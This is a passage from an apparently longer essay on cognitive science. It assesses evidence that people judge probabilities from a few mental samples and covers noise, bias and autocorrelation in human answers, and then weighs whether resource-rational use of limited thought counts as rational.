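The results favored the Bayesian sampler in all four experiments, because the left end of the line was reliably below zero each time. Only a minority of individuals showed this clearly, but simulations suggested that three answers per question are too few to expect a clear result from most people. The simulations also supported the test for whole groups, which detected imaginary cases in all 100 simulated experiments that included them and in none of the 100 without them.

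The estimated prior strengths of 0.24 to 0.35 are also close to the 0.27 that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had derived by an unrelated method, from how people use words such as "doubtful".

However, these results imply that the prior pulls judgments towards 50% only slightly. The estimates of *d* are between 4% and 8%, whereas the sums of judgments in Costello and Watts' experiments implied about 25%. The participants and questions differed, but the gap is large. People may both misread some samples and then add imaginary cases. The variance test would not reveal the misreading, because misreading moves judgments along the line without shifting the line itself.

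The test also assumes that a person draws the same number of samples for every question. Suppose people only misread samples, but draw ten for an event they judge at 10% on average and five for one they judge at 50%. The variances are 0.009 and 0.05, and a line through these points has a left end of −0.014, even though nobody added imaginary cases. The Bayesian sampler's explanation of the conjunction fallacy itself assumes that people draw different numbers of samples for single events and conjunctions.

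Even so, response noise alone does not easily explain the spread. The spread is largest for judgments near 50% and falls towards both ends. This fall is steeper than bell-shaped errors cut off at 0% and 100% would produce at the observed level of noise. A rule of thumb would fit only if its inputs varied the way samples do.

### When each answer depends on earlier ones

A person's error on one answer helps predict their error on the next, which would not happen if the errors were independent. In the simplest demonstration, people hear how long an interval lasts and then tap a key repeatedly, trying to leave the same interval between taps. Sanborn and colleagues describe a participant who tried to tap every three seconds for 1,000 trials without feedback.

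The estimates in such experiments have features that independent errors drawn from a bell curve lack. Most changes from one estimate to the next are small, but a few are huge. Changes rare enough that a bell curve would put them three standard deviations from the average are actually about five away. Large changes also tend to follow large ones, whether up or down, and small changes tend to follow small ones.

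The third feature is long-range autocorrelation, meaning that today's error resembles not only the last one but also errors made long before. If each error had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one and no other link to the past, the correlation across 50 trials would be only 0.005. In people, it fades much more slowly. Researchers measure this by splitting the series of estimates into slow and fast fluctuations. The strength *S* of a fluctuation with frequency *f* follows

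$$S(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

Independent errors give an α of 0, and a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, gives an α of 2. For people, α is near 1.

In ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), each sample resembles the one before it, and large jumps are rare. A variant called Metropolis-coupled MCMC runs several searches at once. One explores the person's actual beliefs, while the others explore flattened versions of them, in which it is easier to move between distant possibilities. When the main search swaps places with another, it makes a large jump. Statisticians designed this method for problems with several separate good answers, where a single search can get stuck on one.

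This algorithm best reproduced the long-range autocorrelation in people's time estimates in a comparison of three algorithms described by Castillo and colleagues. It also produces large jumps and clusters of large changes, though Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that its jumps may be less extreme than people's unless the underlying belief itself has unusually long tails. In a price-prediction task, it fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling did.

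Processes other than sampling could leave similar traces. Attention may wander over seconds, tiredness may build up over minutes, and mood may change over an hour. The sum of several such drifts has a spectrum close to 1/*f*. Dependence on the past can also come from learning. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that if precise inference is costly, people should gradually discount earlier observations. A belief that the world keeps changing leads to nearly the same discounting. Evidence for sampling is therefore stronger when one algorithm reproduces several features than when it reproduces the autocorrelation alone.

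Correlated samples also help to explain why estimates of the number of samples differ so much. If neighbouring samples have a correlation *r*, a long run of *N* samples is worth about

$$N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 45 samples are worth only five. The variance test measures roughly this effective number. Its estimates of three to seven samples may therefore be compatible with the 170 that Dasgupta and colleagues fitted to judgments made in five seconds.

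### One process for six kinds of answer

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler, which uses a single run of samples to explain probability judgments, estimates, confidence intervals, choices, confidence and response times. In the earlier example of judging whether a picture contains more than 25 dots, suppose the person stops sampling once one answer leads by three.

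Say the samples are 26, 24, 27, 28 and 29. "More than 25" is ahead by four to one, so the person chooses it. The response time reflects five samples. If asked for an estimate, the person gives the last sample, 29. Adding one imaginary case for each answer gives a confidence in the choice of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 71%. If the samples had been 27, 28 and 30, the person would have stopped after three with a confidence of 80%. The model therefore predicts that people feel surer of answers they reach quickly.

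Drawing only a few samples also explains why people give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Someone who draws five samples might use the second lowest and second highest as the ends of a 60% interval. Even if the samples were independent and came from accurate beliefs, the true value would lie in that interval only a third of the time, because a few samples seldom reach the extremes.

Errors can take longer than correct answers in this model, which can't happen in the simplest drift-diffusion model. A search that stays near 25 produces samples above and below it, so the person takes a long time to decide and is more likely to be wrong.

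Explaining six measures with one process is a strength, because the process is less likely to fit each one by luck. But Zhu and colleagues aimed to reproduce the direction of these effects, not their exact size in any one task. The model also has several settings, including the threshold, the prior, the number of searches and their step size. A stricter test would estimate these settings from a person's choices and then predict the same person's confidence intervals.

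The model also has gaps. According to Sanborn and colleagues, researchers have not yet applied it to tasks like the card experiment, and would need to extend it to cover choices between gambles. They say sampling doesn't obviously explain why noise grows in proportion to the size of what people perceive. Sensory noise, or the imprecise perception of numbers, remains a better explanation.

### Twenty answers to the same causal question

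Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, asked each person six types of reasoning question 20 times each. They disguised the repetitions, because people would normally recognise a repeated question. The questions were about systems in which one cause has two effects, such as an economy in which one condition affects two others. The researchers changed the subject matter, swapped the two effects and asked about either the presence or the absence of a feature. The analysis covered 29 people.

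A person's answers to the same type of question differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average. This variation was larger in the first part of the experiment, then levelled off. If people had recognised the repetitions, we would expect it to keep shrinking.

The researchers compared five explanations:

- People imagine a limited number of cases by the mutation sampler described earlier, then combine them with a prior.
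- People work out the correct answer, and noise of the same size distorts every response.
- People sometimes misread which features are present.
- People calculate correctly but use slightly different values for the strength of the causes each time.
- People base their answers on remembered or imagined cases, so they vary more when relevant cases are rare.

They also combined each explanation with guessing, in which a person says 50% on some trials.

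All five explanations predicted the average answers with a typical error of 5 to 6 points, so the averages did not separate them. When the researchers used every answer instead, the mutation sampler fitted best for 17 of the 29 people. The correct answer with response noise fitted best for eight, and the other four were split between varying strengths and remembered cases. The misreading explanation was not the best fit for anyone.

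The mutation sampler also came closest to matching people's violations of independence, which response noise around a correct answer can't produce. But none of the models explained how variability changed with the question, a serious failure for models meant to explain variability. People's answers varied least when they knew the state of only one of the other two features, and more when they knew both.

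Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, recommend testing people's strategy separately from the imprecision of their calculations, because a good strategy and a rule of thumb can both be noisy. Kolvoort and colleagues combined response noise only with correct reasoning or guessing. The feature-counting rule described earlier might have fitted as well as the mutation sampler if they had added response noise to it too.

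### Fitting sampling models to one person

Such comparisons are difficult because, for many sampling models, nobody can calculate how probable a given set of answers is. Castillo and colleagues released the samplr software in 2026 to make it easier to simulate these models and compare them with people. They illustrate the method with a person who hears that several dice add up to 11 and wants to know how many there were. The person can roll different numbers of dice many times, keep only the rolls that add up to 11, and count how many dice each of those rolls used.

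The same method works for models of thinking. A researcher simulates thousands of sets of answers from each model, keeps those that resemble a person's answers and checks which model produced most of them. Because an exact match is almost impossible, the researcher compares summaries, such as how often the person repeats an answer. The result can depend on which summaries the researcher chooses and which settings they allow for each model.

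In the worked example, people named heights at random, as if drawing slips of paper from a bag. They repeated themselves too rarely, and successive heights were too close together. Castillo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of six sampling algorithms had produced a simulated sequence. It was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 83% for random guessing. The sequences therefore help identify the algorithm, but conclusions about any one person are still uncertain.

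The best-fitting algorithm combined several searches with momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. A different algorithm fits time estimates best, and the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler uses that one. People may adapt their sampling to the task, or the idea of a single process may be too simple. This example compares sampling algorithms only with each other, so it can't show that people sample at all. The software can also simulate the Bayesian sampler and its autocorrelated version, but the researcher has to supply a serious random-error model to compare them with.

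### Less noise but more bias

If noise and bias both came from drawing too few samples, people with less noise should also have less bias. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023) did not find this pattern in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*. They gave 80 students six problems about a person drawn from a group, such as 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. The students read that the person enjoys science fiction and writing code, then judged the probability that the person was an engineer.

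This kind of problem usually has no correct answer, because nobody knows how many engineers and lawyers fit the description. The researchers therefore asked each student to estimate those percentages first. If a student said 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers, the correct answer for that student was

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 90 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

They adjusted the group sizes so that the correct answer was 25%, 50% or 75% for everyone, with two problems of each kind. The students also took a six-item test of cognitive reflection, which measures how often people reject a tempting wrong answer.

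| Correct answers on the reflection test | Average error (percentage points) | Average size of error, ignoring direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.7 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 4 | −3.0 | 20.3 |
| 5 or 6 | −11.9 | 17.2 |

More reflective students were closer to the correct answer on each problem, but their errors were more often in the same direction. The errors of less reflective students mostly cancelled out. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that careful thinking can produce its own bias when people apply an imperfect method consistently.

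But each student answered each problem only once, so the study didn't measure noise in the sense used here. A student might rely entirely on the description in one problem and on the group sizes in another, and would do the same if asked again. Those errors would cancel without being random, and the researchers suggest that something like this happened.

The average error can also miss conservatism. Across all students, the average answers were 33%, 47% and 56% when the correct answers were 25%, 50% and 75%. A pull towards 50% raises the low answers and lowers the high ones, so these errors cancel out in an average over all six problems. The less reflective students may therefore have been at least as biased, in a way this measure doesn't detect. Repeating each problem would show whether their answers were noisy.

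### Which observations separate the accounts

These observations help to tell the accounts apart:

- **People rarely reverse their choices when one option is plainly better, but often do so otherwise.** A constant rate of slips can't explain this, and neither can counting a few independently imagined outcomes.
- **Errors grow with the number of pieces of evidence.** Response noise would stay the same.
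- **People give different answers to identical problems.** A faulty rule without noise would give the same answer each time.
- **Probability judgments vary most near 50%.** Response noise of constant size would spread them about equally everywhere.
- **The variation falls to zero before the average judgment reaches 0% or 100%.** This favours imaginary cases over misread samples, provided that people draw similar numbers of samples for different questions.

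These do not, at least by themselves:

- **Average probability judgments of single events and conjunctions.** Misread samples and imaginary cases predict the same values.
- **Average causal judgments.** All five explanations fit them about equally well.
- **Long-range autocorrelation.** Sampling can produce it, but so can several slow changes in attention, tiredness or mood.
- **Errors that cancel across different problems.** They may be random, or they may come from consistent rules that err in opposite directions.

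## Does an efficient use of limited thought count as rational?

Even if experiments proved that people judge probabilities from a few mental samples, we would still not know whether they think well. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev used running to make a similar point in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' article on resource-rational analysis. Almost everyone sprints 60 metres and jogs 1,000, so people do adapt to the limits of their muscles. But a jogger is unlikely to run at exactly the best pace.

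To conclude that people are rational because they use their limited time and memory efficiently, one needs three premises:

1. The limits and costs in the model are the person's real ones.
2. The procedure in the model is the best one available under those limits.
3. Using the best available procedure is all that rationality requires.

In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, their reply to critics, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) mostly claim less than this. They treat optimality as a working assumption that helps researchers find plausible mental procedures, and accept that a successful model shows only that the assumption is useful. But in the original article they also suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality. This redefinition needs all three premises, and under it an efficient error would no longer count as a bias.

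### Are the limits real?

The first premise is hard to test because researchers often choose the penalty for each step of thinking to fit the data. In the simplified anchoring model, the bias left at the optimal stopping point rises in proportion to that penalty, so any bias smaller than the person's initial one is optimal under some penalty. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single measurement whether the person stopped at the right time.

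Critics had already raised this problem with Bayesian models, which treat people as combining prior beliefs with evidence roughly as probability theory requires. In 2011, the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many of these models are poorly constrained because they specify too little about mental processes. A year later, Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can alter the assumed prior beliefs, evidence and goals until almost any behaviour looks optimal. They added that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler ones that also predict fairly good performance.

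Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misunderstood why researchers build Bayesian models and had not tested the approach against specific alternatives. They argued that an optimal solution can help explain what a mental process is for. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers also take a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal.

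Resource-rational models also let researchers adjust the assumed limits on thinking. In their commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that these models assume a limit on time for some topics, and on memory or attention for others. They would use one limit for every topic, the amount of information a mental process can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind has different kinds of limits, since running out of time differs from running out of memory.

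Adam Sanborn and colleagues support the approach but raise a further difficulty. We can't use efficiency to choose among three rival explanations of errors in probability judgment, because there is an efficiency argument for each. Averaging two probabilities can be more accurate than combining them correctly when both are noisy, quantum models reduce what the mind has to represent, and sampling saves time.

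Some errors also go in the wrong direction, which a shortage of thought wouldn't obviously cause. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which people lifted a 250-gram box alone, and then together with two 30-gram boxes. The single box felt heavier than all three together. Lieder and Griffiths responded with a model in which people estimate size and density separately, pull each estimate towards what they expect, and multiply the two.

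Suppose, as an invented example, that people expect a size of two boxes and a density of 175 grams per box. If they pull their size and density estimates halfway towards these values, the single box seems to weigh 319 grams and the three together 348, so there is no illusion. If they still pull the size estimates halfway but the density estimates only a quarter of the way, the single box seems to weigh 347 grams and the three together 303, and the illusion appears. The model can explain either result, so it needs independent evidence of how strongly people rely on each expectation.

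Mandelbaum and colleagues' other example is a 1975 study of people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God. Those who accepted a fabricated news report of evidence against this belief came to hold the belief more strongly. Lieder and Griffiths cite models in which this reaction can be rational. But Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that models of this kind assume people distrust the source, whereas these people believed the report.

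### Measuring a cost in one task and using it in another

The claim becomes testable if researchers estimate the cost of thinking in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. In the anchoring example, where each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias, a final bias of 0.90 implies a cost of 0.20 per step. In a second task, where each step removes only a tenth of the remaining bias, the same person should stop with a bias of about 1.90. If the person stops at 0.90 again, the model has failed, but a researcher could still rescue it by saying that steps cost less in the second task, so the cost has to be fixed before the new data are seen. The published anchoring model casts doubt on whether an estimated cost carries over to other tasks, since its fitted cost per step rose enormously when people also had to do a memory task.

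Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring limits such as processing speed and memory directly. Where that is impossible, they suggest judging a model by how well it predicts findings it was not built to explain. Rahnev wants models with no adjustable parameters and says very few papers use them. Another precaution is to check whether a prediction holds across many possible limits. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) does this with models of how people learn sequences, simulating a range of memory and computing limits instead of fitting them to participants' answers.

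Children offer another test, because their memory and self-control are weaker than adults' and researchers can measure both. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that on a simple task, six- and seven-year-olds were as good as adults at combining what they had learned with what they saw. The children could evidently use the right method, so limited memory or self-control may explain why they do worse on harder tasks. But this doesn't show that they make the best use of the memory they have.

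An apparent limit on a person's thinking may also be a choice. *Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) examined whether people represent what they see in a simple way or keep track of many possible interpretations. Its three experiments made shortcuts progressively less effective. When shortcuts stopped working, the models that best fitted people's behaviour changed from ones with simple representations to ones with complex representations. Someone who had seen only the easy task might have concluded that people couldn't form complex representations. The result is good evidence that people adapt their effort to the task, so we should be careful about inferring a person's limits from their behaviour.

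### Who finds the best procedure?

Even if the limits are real, somebody or something has to find the best procedure under them. In the earlier example, where each second costs €0.50, the rough estimate was the best of three procedures, with a net reward of €7.50 against €5.50 for a quick guess. If the person needs five seconds to work out which is best, that costs €2.50 and leaves them with €5, less than they would have got by guessing at once. They would have done better not to compare the procedures, but working that out also takes time, as does deciding whether to work it out.

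Iris van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham have raised a related objection, that a theorist can't assume a quick approximation will be a good one. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time it takes grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases. For example, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years to find the most probable combination of 60 yes-or-no facts by checking each one. Better methods exist for some problems of this kind, but nobody knows one that is fast for all of them. In 2011, the three researchers showed that even getting close to the right answer is intractable in general.

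Searching for a good procedure can be just as hard. There are about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for turning ten yes-or-no clues into a yes-or-no decision, and neither evolution nor a lifetime of learning could try them all. Researchers who use resource-rational models rarely address this problem. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) points out that they usually take a limitation as given and use it to predict behaviour, without asking what a procedure can compute.

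The best reply is that people don't need a method that works for every possible problem. Many everyday problems have a structure that makes them easier, and similar rules often do about equally well, so small improvements can add up over generations or years of practice. This makes it plausible that people have good procedures, but not that they have the best ones. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say that finding the best way to decide is even harder than making the best decision, so a resource-rational person will sometimes think too little and sometimes too much.

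The philosopher Matteo Colombo objects that we then can't call anyone irrational until we know how close to the best procedure they have to come. Lieder and Griffiths propose extending the theory to cover the best way to choose procedures under limits. But something would have to find that way of choosing too, so the same problem arises at that level.

### Learning which strategy to use

People may avoid the regress in practice because choosing a strategy is a skill. In 2017, Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will work on a given kind of problem and how long it will take. They can then choose quickly, without trying every strategy. Someone who has sorted many piles of papers, for instance, might know at a glance whether a pile is big enough to need a system. The researchers' experiments supported this model and suggested that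 people learn to use imperfect strategies more efficiently with practice.

Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method for calculating the best strategy for a task. In one task, people chose between bets and had to click to see what each would pay under different outcomes. When stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the method produced a strategy that researchers had not described before. A person using it checks only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops at the first one that is good enough. A later experiment found that people used this strategy on the kind of problem for which it is best. This is better evidence than most because the strategy was calculated rather than derived from people's answers.

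In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but their steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. If many strategies work almost equally well, people have little reason to find the best one. In that case, their behaviour is evidence that they think efficiently, but not that their particular procedure is optimal.

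Learned strategies can also outlast the limits that made them useful. Kimele Persaud and colleagues imagine a child with a small working memory who learns to search for answers only near an initial guess. The child's memory grows, but the habit already works, so it is unclear what would prompt them to look for a better one. As an adult, they may make errors that their current limits don't explain.

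### A sure loss

The third premise conflicts with an older view, on which a rational person's beliefs must also be consistent. The standard argument for that view, which the coconut example relied on, is that a bookmaker can exploit inconsistent beliefs. The conjunction fallacy exposes people to the same kind of loss. In the earlier example, a person gave one event a 21% chance and a combination that includes it a 29% chance. Suppose the event is rain tomorrow and the combination is rain with thunder. The person should then be willing to buy a ticket for €29 that is worth €100 if it rains with thunder, and to sell a ticket for €21 that is worth €100 if it rains at all.

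| What happens | Gain on the ticket bought | Gain on the ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with thunder | €71 | −€79 | −€8 |
| Rain without thunder | −€29 | −€79 | −€108 |
| No rain | −€29 | €21 | −€8 |

The person loses at least €8 whatever the weather. The inconsistency also makes the forecasts worse when nobody bets, which matters because few people meet bookmakers who know their beliefs, and anyone can refuse a bet. Suppose we penalize each forecast by its squared distance from what happens, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing both answers with 25% would reduce the total penalty in every case.

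| What happens | Penalty for 21% and 29% | Penalty for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain with thunder | 1.128 | 1.125 |
| Rain without thunder | 0.708 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 0.128 | 0.125 |

Similarly, for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set would be more accurate however things turn out. Colombo lists this among the arguments for the older standard and doubts that such arguments carry over to resource rationality.

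The weather example gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' view that accuracy matters more than consistency to a mind with few samples. If the true chances are 10% for rain and 8% for rain with thunder, the average penalty is 0.220 for the inconsistent answers, 0.215 for answering 25% to both questions and 0.164 for giving the true chances. Removing the inconsistency reduces the penalty by only about 2%, while knowing the true chances would reduce it by about 26%. A person with a little more time should probably spend it improving the estimates rather than making the existing ones agree.

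The philosopher David Thorstad has developed a more general version of this view. He argues that limited minds face a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. For example, using different methods for different problems may make someone more accurate, but the methods will sometimes give conflicting answers. Insisting on consistency could mean giving up some of the best methods. Checking all of one's beliefs for conflicts is also intractable in general, so no limited mind could fully meet the older standard.

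Limited thought is a good excuse for conflicts between judgments that a person makes weeks apart. It is a weaker excuse when the two statements are next to each other on a page, as in the Linda problem, because checking whether one includes the other takes only a moment. Skipping that check may still be reasonable for someone with no stake in the answer, but it would be foolish if they were about to bet on it.

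### When simple rules win without saving time

Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a longer calculation, even when people have unlimited time and mental capacity, because a complicated method can fit chance patterns in limited data. They call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment where people use it.

Suppose a baker has years of records for total sales but only four weeks of figures for each day of the week. Average sales on a given weekday typically differ from the overall average by 10 loaves, while sales on any one day vary around that weekday's average by about 40. Estimating each weekday's average from its four figures gives a typical error of 40/√4 = 20 loaves, while using the overall average for every weekday gives a typical error of only 10. More thought about the same four figures would not change this, although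 25 weeks of figures would reduce the weekday estimates' typical error to 8 loaves.

A baker who knows how much weekdays usually differ can do better than either by combining the four figures with the overall average in the right proportions, which reduces the typical error to about 9 loaves. But if the baker thinks that weekdays differ by 40 loaves instead of 10, the same calculation gives an error of about 16, which is worse than ignoring the weekday. The case for simple rules is therefore strongest when people don't know enough about their environment to set up the longer calculation properly.

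Both approaches can defend the same rule, but they disagree about what people should do when they have more time. A person who uses a simple rule to save effort should switch to a longer calculation when there is plenty of time, whereas the baker shouldn't switch until there is more data. Some biases may therefore persist when deadlines are long without being irrational, but a researcher who claims this has to show that the rule does better in the environment where people use it.

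The philosopher Thomas Icard has argued that limits on memory can make even random choices rational. In a well-known puzzle, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether they have already passed the first. The first exit is worth nothing, the second €4, and driving past both €1. A driver who always turns off gets nothing, and one who always drives on gets €1. A driver who goes on two thirds of the time at each exit gets €1.33 on average:

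$$4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

So variation in a person's choices isn't always a fault. But most of the variation in experiments occurs in tasks where a forgetful person would gain nothing by choosing at random, so it has to be justified some other way.

Icard and Noah Goodman also calculated how many factors a limited mind should consider when reasoning about causes. As Lieder and Griffiths report, it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant. This helps explain why people overlook alternative causes more often when they predict an effect than when they infer the cause of an effect.

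### Good habits in the wrong place

A British pedestrian in Paris who looks right before stepping into the road is following a habit that works well at home. The habit is sensible, but looking the wrong way is still a mistake. How much we blame the pedestrian depends on whether they had reason to notice that traffic drives on the other side and how easily they could have acted on it.

The same applies to people in laboratory tasks. A habit of treating numbers in questions as hints may serve people well in conversation, but it makes their estimates worse when the number comes from a wheel of fortune, even though they then have good evidence that the number is irrelevant. Whether they were irrational depends on how easily they could have ignored the number and how much a better answer was worth to them. A better answer to a question about the United Nations may have been worth very little to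 people who were paid a flat fee.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus don't think limits on thought excuse much irrational behavior. In an earlier paper, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, they complained that researchers choose the tasks and models that make people look good. Their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths points to drunk drivers, people who die while taking selfies and parachutists who forget to pull the cord, all of whom had a great deal at stake. Memory tricks also show that training can overcome some ordinary limits on memory, so not every lapse is inevitable.

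Lieder and Griffiths reply that a procedure can be best on average and still fail badly in particular cases. They are right, so a few dramatic failures can't refute the theory. They also suggest that human memory may be better suited to the conditions in which it evolved than to modern ones. This may explain why people forget long numbers, but it doesn't make the methods they use now rational. Similarly, a strong appetite for sugar may have helped people when sugar was scarce, but that doesn't make it rational to eat too much of it today.

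Christopher Kalbach, another philosopher, objects that facts about how the mind evolved can't tell us how people ought to think. His example is Timon, the meerkat in *The Lion King*, who believes that stars are fireflies stuck in the sky. The belief takes no effort and does Timon no harm, so on Lieder and Griffiths' view it seems more rational than Galileo's years of work. Lieder and Griffiths answer that how rational a belief is depends on what the thinker values. For someone who wants most to understand the universe, thousands of hours of astronomy can be the best use of a limited mind.

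This answers the point about Galileo but not the one about Timon, who has no evidence for the belief about fireflies. It may be sensible not to investigate the stars and still unreasonable to feel sure what they are without evidence. Thorstad's work on inquiry allows for this by separating how people should investigate from what they should believe.

Limited thought excuses an error least when the stakes are high, the same question comes up often and help is available. Bowers and Davis cite a study in which only 22% of general practitioners correctly worked out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. Few people can do this calculation reliably in their heads, but a doctor can use a calculator or a printed table, just as pilots use checklists instead of trusting their memories. The best procedure available to the doctor includes those tools, so relying on a quick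 impression is irrational even by the standard of resource rationality.
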